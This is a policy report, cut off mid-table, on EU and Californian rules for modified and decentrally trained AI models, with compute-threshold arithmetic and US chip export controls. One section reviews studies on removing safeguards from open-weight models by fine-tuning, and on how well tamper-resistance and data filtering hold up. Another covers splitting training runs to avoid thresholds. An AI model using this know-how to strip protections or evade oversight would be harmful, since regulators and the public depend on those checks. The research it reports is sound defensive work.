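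Compute is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Pre-training has to build knowledge of language and the world from nothing, which takes trillions of tokens, while fine-tuning can change how the model uses knowledge it already has. In *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, researchers at Meta and several universities turned a pre-trained 65-billion-parameter model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of cases.

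A small amount of training can also improve a model's abilities. DeepSeek's modified version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat Alibaba's own model by 15 points on hard science questions. DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples. Alibaba had trained the original on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. DeepSeek's training would have used a third as much compute only if each example had been millions of tokens long.

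### The one-third rule

The AI Act gives no test for when a changed model becomes someone else's responsibility. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission borrowed a principle from EU product law, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. A downstream modifier, meaning anyone who changes a model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf, becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

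Tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, or several dozen novels' worth of text, takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7, or about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. The original training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 500,000 times as much as the tuning. At the chip speed the Commission assumes, the tuning would take one H100 about 16 minutes. To reach the threshold, the modifier would need 5 trillion tokens and nearly six days on a thousand H100s. Even the largest ordinary case of fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of, at 14% of the original compute, would use less than half the threshold.

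The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same text requires more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore treat people who modify large models more strictly than those who make the same change to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

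When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, the company still holds the weights, and the Commission treats this as an important factor in deciding which of them made the modification. A customer who fine-tunes a local copy holds the weights and is clearly the one who modified the model. The original provider never has to apply the one-third test to its own changes, as the law firm Orrick explains in a note on the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025). The provider's later training of the same model counts as part of that model's life cycle, however much compute it uses.

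In paragraph 63 of its guidelines, the Commission sets the threshold for modifiers at a third of the original model's compute. In paragraph 64, it substitutes fixed figures only if the modifier can't be expected to know that number and can't estimate it. The fixed figures are a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields correctly presents them as a fallback, but the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives them as the general rule.

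The difference can be large, as these examples show. Epoch AI estimated the compute for the last three models. The fallback for the last two assumes that they count as models with systemic risk.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows or can estimate it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8-billion-parameter example | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
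| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Someone who trained the 8-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens would use 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That person would be a provider under the website's version of the rule but not under the Commission's. The fallback should rarely matter for open models whose developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens, because anyone can estimate the compute from those figures.

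### Where the rule falls short

The one-third threshold is only an indication of a significant change, and DeepSeek's version of Qwen shows that it can miss one. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest post by a group of compliance professionals (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), also argues that the threshold may miss changes that use little compute but have a large effect on risk. It treats whether such changes create duties as an open question.

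They describe two ways businesses can handle the uncertainty. A cautious company documents every adaptation, even where the law may not require it. A more pragmatic one assumes it has no provider duties unless it passes the compute threshold or clearly changes the model's behaviour, generality or risk, and accepts that it may have to defend that view later. One company in their examples sold chatbots built on GPT-4 and had changed only the instructions and the documents the model could search. It concluded that it wasn't a model provider but still kept technical documentation.

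The arithmetic leaves another gap just below the threshold for systemic risk. When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights towards the new model's total. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. That is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute. The same can happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, but the amount of compute alone would not make anyone the provider. The Commission's rules on modifiers also do not specify how to treat a series of people who each add a little compute.

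### What a modifier owes, and what nobody owes

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data. The copyright policy and the public summary of training content also need to cover only the data used for the modification. A modifier outside the EU has to appoint a representative inside it as well. The Act's open-source exemption lifts the documentation and representative requirements for modifiers too, but only if the licence meets the Commission's definition of free. Licences that allow only non-commercial use, which hobbyists often choose, don't qualify.

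The modifier's burden is much heavier if the original model carried systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues point out that it's unclear what someone who substantially modifies one of those models must do before then. The modifier may have to add to documentation that doesn't exist yet.

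Below the threshold, it is unclear who answers for the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds nothing in the Act or the guidelines on who must keep a modified model compliant if it doesn't count as a new one. The firm thinks they implicitly suggest that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. This could work for a company that hosts its customers' modified versions, but it makes little sense for an adapter that a stranger trained at home, because the provider has no way to find the adapter or document its biases.

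The rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) showed no revision in May. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission published them on 18 July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, released a new set of answers in 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties may shift under these answers depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the result. That sounds somewhat broader than a pure compute test, though CADE reports no new numerical threshold. If the Commission raises the 10^25 threshold, the fallback for models with systemic risk will rise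 with it.

### A hospital, a hobbyist and a private user

The AI Act regulates models separately from AI systems, the finished applications people build around models. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a model and a system can have different providers, and that both providers can have duties. A deployer is someone who uses a system in their work.

| Role | How someone acquires it | Main duties |
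|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Placing a general-purpose model on the market, or changing one significantly | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, plus safety duties if the model carries systemic risk |
| System provider | Supplying an AI system under their own name, or building one for their own use | For high-risk systems: risk management, technical documentation and an assessment before use |
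| Deployer | Using an AI system professionally | For high-risk systems: following the instructions, human oversight and monitoring |

A hospital that tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of its own discharge letters can't avoid the model rules just by keeping the result in-house. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. But the hospital still wouldn't become a model provider, because its tuning would need 500,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

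The system rules matter much more here. If the hospital builds its own software around the model, it is likely to be both the system's provider and its deployer. Software that drafts letters for a doctor to check is unlikely to be high-risk. Software that suggests diagnoses may well be a medical device, and it is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that this summer's amendments postponed the duties for such products to 2 August 2028. Emergency triage is on a separate list of high-risk uses, and the duties for those start on 2 December 2027.

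A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities face stricter treatment. A private hospital that retuned its exempt diagnostic model in 2029 could therefore bring it under the Act. The test does not depend on compute, so retuning on 10 million tokens might be enough. Data protection law also applies from the start if the letters contain patients' personal data.

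Suppose a hobbyist tunes the same model on the same amount of text and posts the variant on Hugging Face. In the Commission's examples, uploading a model to a public repository places it on the market, and the uploader, not the website, is the provider. The hobbyist still has no provider duties, because the change is far below the threshold. The upload may also be excluded because the Act requires a commercial activity. If the hobbyist shares only the adapter, which is useless without the original model, it is unclear how the Commission's rules on modifiers apply, because they don't mention adapters.

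Lowering the threshold would achieve little in this case. A hobbyist who counted as a provider of this model would need a copyright policy and a summary of the tuning data, but no safety tests, because the Act requires those only for models with systemic risk. The variant could be much more dangerous than the original and still comply. Other rules cover some specific harms regardless of the compute used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban, effective from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

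A person who changes a model at home and never shares it has even fewer duties. Nothing reaches the market, so there is no provider. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The exemption ends if the person starts using the system for work, and it is no defence to a crime such as fraud. But the Act gives the authorities nothing to check before harm occurs.

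### How California counts later changes

SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations rather than a one-third rule. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore built a frontier model. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, whereas the EU treats a provider's own changes as part of the original model's lifecycle.

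The law is less clear about outsiders who modify a frontier model, because the modified model's total training exceeds 10^26 operations however little they added. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used or intends to use. On the natural reading, someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model on a gaming card is not a frontier developer, because another company did the original training.

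California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered outsiders who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, close to a third of the bill's main compute threshold, at a cost of over $10 million. None of the three people in the examples above would have come close to qualifying.

### Making safeguards last

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites several studies showing that people have removed the safeguards in open-weight models at little cost. Neither the EU nor California puts duties on most people who could do this, so preventing it depends largely on whether developers can make safeguards harder to remove.

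Some researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards survive later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested prominent examples in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The protection often failed when they made small changes to the original tests, sometimes as small as a different random starting point. The developers had tested their methods against too narrow a range of attempts to remove the safeguards, so a regulator who relied on their results would have overestimated the protection.

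Filtering a model's training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch so that they would never learn the material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than earlier methods. The filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities.

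This is the most encouraging result so far, but by the usual formula the longest of those attempts took only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or seven hours on one H100. The models resisted for that long, and the experiment doesn't show how much longer they would have lasted. They could also still use dangerous information in the prompt, which matters for small models connected to a search tool. Filtering suits knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. A developer probably couldn't filter out the ability to write a persuasive email, because legitimate users need the same skill as fraudsters.

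Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and cyber security, rather than assuming that the safeguards would hold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the result still fell short of o3, OpenAI's closed model from earlier that year, and of the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, and later training methods might produce a more capable model from the same weights. Still, unlike an ordinary safety test of the model as released, this kind of test measures what a determined modifier could do.

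### Whom to regulate

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out three options for governments. The first is to require downstream developers to take steps such as testing modified models for new dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. The second is to require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by building in safeguards or limiting what others may change. The third is to clarify how civil liability law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without new regulation.

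The objection to direct duties is that modifiers are too numerous and too varied. They range from individuals to large corporations, are spread across the world, and are growing in number. Puri's leaderboard alone held over 5,000 open models. Compliance would cost small modifiers proportionately more. They may also lack the information about the original model that they would need to test their own version properly.

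The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026 to developers of some of the most advanced models and to more than 30 companies that had not published their training summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.) The office still has to ask dozens of known companies for a basic document, which suggests it is far from able to supervise thousands of anonymous uploaders.

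Williams and colleagues expect some duties on original developers to be necessary. They want governments to issue guidance for original developers and modifiers, watch how the downstream market develops, and prepare narrow duties for modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They admit that original developers can't predict every modification, that rules aimed only at them could leave a regulator unable to act when safeguards fail, and that some developers may respond by restricting harmless changes.

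For open-weight models, the second option has the stronger case, but only for work done before release. After release, a developer can limit modification only through the licence, which anyone can ignore. EU law also discourages such limits, because a provider whose licence restricts modification loses its open-source exemption. The remaining measures are data filtering and worst-case tests like OpenAI's, and the AI Act doesn't require the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model to do either.

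## Training spread over many sites and many owners

A downloaded model began with one developer, who trained it and can say how much computation that took, even if many people have since changed it. New training methods make this less certain because they let computers in different cities or countries train one model together, over links far slower than those inside a data centre. These computers can also have different owners.

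### Sites and owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two terms that writers on AI policy often use interchangeably. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work across data centres that are far apart. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central body coordinates them. The paper sorts training runs by how many parties supply the computers and how many places the computers are in.

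| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | No known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

Companies distribute training mainly to find enough electricity. In 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is hard to get in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a statement by Dylan Patel, head of the research company SemiAnalysis, that Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

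Training a model at several sites changes little in law when one company is responsible for it. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4.5 wherever it trained the model, and it can add up the computation at all its sites. An inspector has more buildings to visit but can still direct questions to a single company.

INTELLECT-1 fits its place in the table less well. This 10-billion-parameter model from 2024 was trained on computers belonging to many owners on several continents, but the startup Prime Intellect ran the project, and only participants on an approved list could join. The table counts owners and locations, while the definition of decentralised training depends on who coordinates. A run with dozens of owners can still have a single organiser whom a regulator could contact. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training project had yet become fully decentralised.

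### How to train over slow connections

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. After every batch of text, the groups average their corrections, so all the copies stay identical. This method, called data parallelism, needs very fast links. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange over the internet takes 60, so the chips would spend only 4 of every 64 seconds (6.25%) on training.

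DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets the copies work alone for much longer. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from θ. The difference, Δ, records how far its copy has moved.
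4. The sites exchange these differences, usually in compressed form.
5. The sites average the differences, apply the result to θ and begin the next round from the new weights.

For R sites, the last step is:

θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

The number α sets the step size. If α is 1 and there is no compression, the new model is the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging. With 500 training steps between exchanges, the sites in the example train for about 33 minutes and then communicate for one minute, so the chips are busy 97% of the time.

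Compression reduces the traffic further. The largest completed example is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. Its training software divided the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank by a factor of 146, from 131,072 bits to 896. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's difference, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

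In DiLoCo, every participant must have enough memory for the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research instead divide the model's layers into stages and give each participant only one. A batch of text passes from computer to computer through all the stages, and the corrections pass back the same way. The traffic between stages would normally overwhelm a home connection, but the system compresses it about a hundredfold. Gaming cards can therefore help train a model too large for any one of them.

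### What is lost

Some of the efficiency lost in distributed training is time that chips spend waiting. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 82%.

Lidin and colleagues give the 70 seconds for connections of up to 500 megabits a second, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. One participant's compressed update is about 2 GB, and downloading 20 of them at that speed would take over ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each chip rather than each participant.

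Training at separate sites also makes the computation less effective, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern held, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralised one. Kryś and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that DiLoCo-style methods have beaten standard training in some settings and work better as models grow. Both rely on the same 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, so they differ mostly in emphasis. Nobody has tested how much effectiveness is lost when a large model is trained across thousands of sites.

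Splitting the model makes training less efficient. Agora processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100 chips would have. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports about 65% of data-centre speed for a similar system from the company Macrocosmos.

These losses explain why the largest companies are unlikely to train over the ordinary internet, but those companies are developing the same methods for their own sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a system in which a central program merges updates as soon as enough groups of chips have sent them, without waiting for the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, training did useful work 40% of the time with a single group, even when the group could continue with fewer chips, and 86% of the time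 with 16 independent groups. The real experiments used roughly a thousand chips.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

The compute figures below come from the usual formula.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants, up to 14 at once |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
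| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware; at least 70 took part |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone; 330 computers, mostly with consumer cards |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | One company, renting 48 chips |

Training Covenant-72B took nearly five times the compute set by the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, but only about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk and less than 1/200 of California's threshold. It also took less compute than training the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

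Covenant-72B's results were respectable for that budget. It scored 67% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 66% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to prepare better training data. Earlier decentralised models did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Consilience 24%, which is no better than guessing among four answers. Someone looking for a capable model to misuse would do better to download one that a company trained in the usual way.

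Several projects claim to be larger than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, and in March 2026 it announced a public retraining. A comparison on its own website describes that work as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a model people can download today. Parameter count is also a poor way to judge such claims. Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days, when it had used less than 1/700 as much compute. Macrocosmos calls the run a test of whether the system works.

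Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors in its own currency. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the network's community had committed to a model fourteen times as large, and the attempt was due in May 2026. There is little sign that it succeeded. In late July, an advocate of decentralised training still gave the 72-billion-parameter model as the record in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). The new training run shown at Bittensor's conference in September was for an 8-billion-parameter model and cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

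The biggest open project of the autumn is centralised. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that the organisation Open Athena began in August and plans to finish in about three months. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total. Anyone can follow the run online, but Open Athena makes the decisions, and a regulator could easily identify the provider.

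Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. The largest decentralised runs still used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models of any kind, and Epoch thought they would not catch up this decade.

Decentralised training compute seems to have grown more slowly recently than Epoch's twentyfold a year. It grew eightfold in the fifteen months or so between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, a decentralised run would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028, compared with spring 2027 at Epoch's rate. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, so neither date deserves much confidence.

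It is also unclear how much computing power such projects could gather. Epoch compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At the project's peak, its volunteers' computers could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting that figure directly into training compute, because training is a very different kind of work. Epoch's more generous comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for a gigawatt data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But the owners of Bitcoin equipment earn money by running it, and a training network would have to offer a comparable reward.

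### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Compute structuring means dividing a workload so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make this much more feasible, though they are unsure whether anyone will try it. Cloud companies might be able to detect it, but they would probably have to share customer information with one another.

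Splitting a training run across sites or cloud companies does not reduce a developer's duties under the thresholds now in force. The EU and California count all the operations that went into a model, so a run of 10^26 operations across ten sites still counts as 10^26. But splitting makes the rules harder to enforce, because both laws start from the developer's own figure, and anyone checking it at a single site or cloud company will see only part of the total.

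Rules that apply separately to each data centre are easier to evade by splitting a training run across several of them. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, gave an example in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional after the veto of SB 1047. That bill would have made data centres check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and the US Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule. Such a rule needs a threshold because checking every customer would be too burdensome. Ball objects that once the threshold is published, people who want to avoid the check know how small to keep each data centre's share of their run.

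Ball concluded more broadly that compute thresholds suit the next models of a few large companies but will fail as a lasting basis for regulation. He expected progress in multi-site training because almost everyone in AI would gain from it, including startups, universities and Chinese developers short of chips. But he had serious doubts about whether training could span data centres with different owners or mix different types of chip. Covenant-72B has since resolved the first doubt at a modest scale. Agora has partly resolved the second, because its participants used many kinds of graphics card, and smaller tests worked despite tenfold differences between them.

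Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the computing power for a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and connecting the sites would require construction that is easy to notice.

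So far, the evidence on frontier models favours Heim and Pilz. Nearly two years after INTELLECT-1, no decentralised run has come close to frontier models. Ball and Transformer both use "decentralised" to mean training across several data centres. This is also the case in which a short list of owners helps regulators most.

But the argument from a dozen owners is weaker at lower thresholds. Under the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed, a developer needs about 2,300 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's upper threshold, in a hundred days. Far more than a dozen organisations can buy or rent that many, so a regulator can't rely on knowing every possible developer by name at that threshold.

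Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could weaken the argument further. Much of that stage consists of having the model attempt problems and scoring the attempts, which participants can do separately, sending back only text and scores. In 2025 Prime Intellect used over 800 computers in this way to make INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. The company then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. A group that used distributed reinforcement learning on someone else's model would also come under the EU's one-third rule for modifiers.

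In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that developers who want to avoid regulation could in principle train at frontier scale on scattered hardware, though this extrapolates far beyond any run so far. He recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Whistleblowing is well suited to the problem because many people would have to know about a run on that scale.

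### Stopping a run

Some proposals for managing catastrophic risk depend on being able to halt a dangerous model, during training or afterwards. A government can order a company to switch off its data centre, but Kryś and colleagues worry that a true peer-to-peer network, in which the participants' computers coordinate directly with one another, would offer no obvious place to intervene.

The methods that let a training run tolerate unreliable participants also make it hard to stop from outside. Over 40 days, computers joined the Pluralis-8B run 669 times and left it 607 times, and the run kept its speed. A court order forcing one participant to leave would have had about the same effect as any of those departures.

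Still, every run in the table had central parts. Pluralis operated the program that admitted each new computer and the services that monitored the run and saved its progress. Covenant-72B relied on a validator, a program that scored the participants' updates and chose up to 20 for each merge. The participants exchanged those updates through storage from a single company, Cloudflare. During training, an authority could have approached Pluralis, Covenant AI or Cloudflare.

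However, stopping the organiser may not stop the network for long. In April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor, sold about $10 million of its currency and accused one of the network's founders of controlling it centrally. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, reports that other participants restarted Covenant AI's three projects from published code without a central operator. If that account is right, a shutdown order against the company would have delayed the projects. The people who took over may still not have been able to train a comparable model, and the missing trillion-parameter run suggests they may have struggled.

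Once a model's weights are public, stopping the training run no longer helps. Covenant AI released its model under a licence that lets anyone copy it. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open model for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in data centres, so governments can still intervene there. Developers are working on a peer-to-peer network for inference, which would remove that option too.

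Agora's design differs in that no participant ever holds the full weights. People can't simply download the model and retrain it at home, which removes one of the main problems with open-weight models. But the model exists only on the network, and no single participant can withdraw it. Alexander Long, one of Agora's designers, wrote about this "no-off problem" in 2024, and Kryś and colleagues say that developers in the field still had no clear solution a year later.

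### Who is the provider of a shared model

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, when several parties develop a model together, its provider under the European Commission's guidelines is typically the coordinator. Depending on the case, the provider may instead be the collaboration itself.

If Covenant-72B is on the EU market, its provider is almost certainly Covenant AI, regardless of who owned the chips. Covenant AI's team chose the training text, set the schedule and published the weights. The team also lengthened the schedule when fewer participants joined than it required, and reduced the size of the merging step when progress stalled late in the run.

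The provider of Covenant-72B would probably have light duties, because the model is well below the systemic-risk threshold and its licence appears to meet the Commission's conditions for free and open-source models. The exemption is still in doubt because a provider that monetises its model loses it. The monetisation practices that Freshfields lists mostly involve charging users or making them buy something else. Bittensor instead paid contributors in a tradable currency, which the guidelines don't clearly cover.

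The rule is unclear when no one coordinates the training. Suppose 70 strangers run the same published software, which merges their model updates by a fixed method. At the end, each has a complete copy of the model, and one uploads it under a pseudonym.

The software's author might never have started a training run or known about this one. The collaboration could be the provider, but the Commission could hardly fine a group without a legal form. The uploader took part in the training and made the model available, and is the most workable choice of provider for a small model if the upload counts as a commercial activity and the Commission can identify them.

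For a model with systemic risk, the provider's duties start with pre-training, when nobody yet knows who will upload the result. Treating the uploader as the provider would therefore assign those duties too late. Because participants join and leave, perhaps nobody could estimate the final compute for the early notification either.

The Commission could narrow this gap by stating that anyone who launches a run, or controls who may join it, counts as its coordinator. That would cover every run in the table. It would not cover a project that operates with no one in charge, but no such project can yet train a large model.

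### The case for decentralised training

Supporters of decentralised training make two main arguments. The first is that it could give access to private data. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, car sensor records and security camera footage, which their owners hesitate to hand over to an AI company. In a DiLoCo-style run, a hospital could train its copy on its own records and send out only the changes to the weights. Because the records would never leave the building or cross a border, countries might also find it easier to cooperate. The method seems to work even when participants have very different data.

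The 2026 runs all used public web text, so none of them tested training on private data. Covenant-72B's method of detecting cheats would not work with private data in its present form. Its validator checked whether each participant's update improved the model more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, so it had to have access to both. A project training on hospital records would have to trust its members or find another check. Publishing the summary of training content that EU law requires would also be harder, since no one would have seen all of the data.

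The second argument is that models owned by many people would leave less power with a few companies. Kryś and colleagues take this seriously but don't say whether decentralisation is good or bad overall. Fair Observer's article goes much further and claims that the main objections about feasibility, cost and scale no longer hold. It presents Covenant-72B as proof that training can happen entirely outside corporate data centres, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. Cruz puts the cost of renting eight at about $50 an hour. Training for Pluralis-8B was far more open to ordinary people, but it used about a twentieth as much compute.

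Large companies can also adopt any method that works, as Google's research shows, and they have many more chips to use it on. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect them to keep their lead. Decentralised training might still matter if the companies that now release open models stopped doing so, because volunteers could use it to train their own. Those models would probably be well behind the frontier, but no company could withdraw them.

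## Imported chips and export controls that count computing power

Training an AI model requires chips, whether it happens in one data centre or on computers in several countries, and most countries import the best ones. The United States controls much of this trade, even though TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan. The US foreign direct product rule applies American export law to many goods made abroad with American technology. The US government can therefore require a licence when a server company in Mexico sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a customer in Malaysia.

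The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. At first its limits depended mainly on how fast each chip was and who was buying it. Since November 2026 they have also depended on how much computing power a data centre abroad rents to Chinese companies.

### How the rules measure a chip

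The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the measure that American rules still use, total processing performance or TPP:

TPP = S × L

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Without the multiplication, the chip's rating would double when its user switched to shorter numbers.

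The 2023 controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever use it is sold for. They can also cover slower chips, but only if the maker designs or markets them for data centres. For those chips the bureau also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This makes it harder to get round the limit by using many small, efficient chips. The ratings below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

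| Hardware | TPP | Position under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots and drones | about 1,100 | Outside |
| L4, a small server card | about 1,900 | Controlled, because it is dense and sold for data centres |
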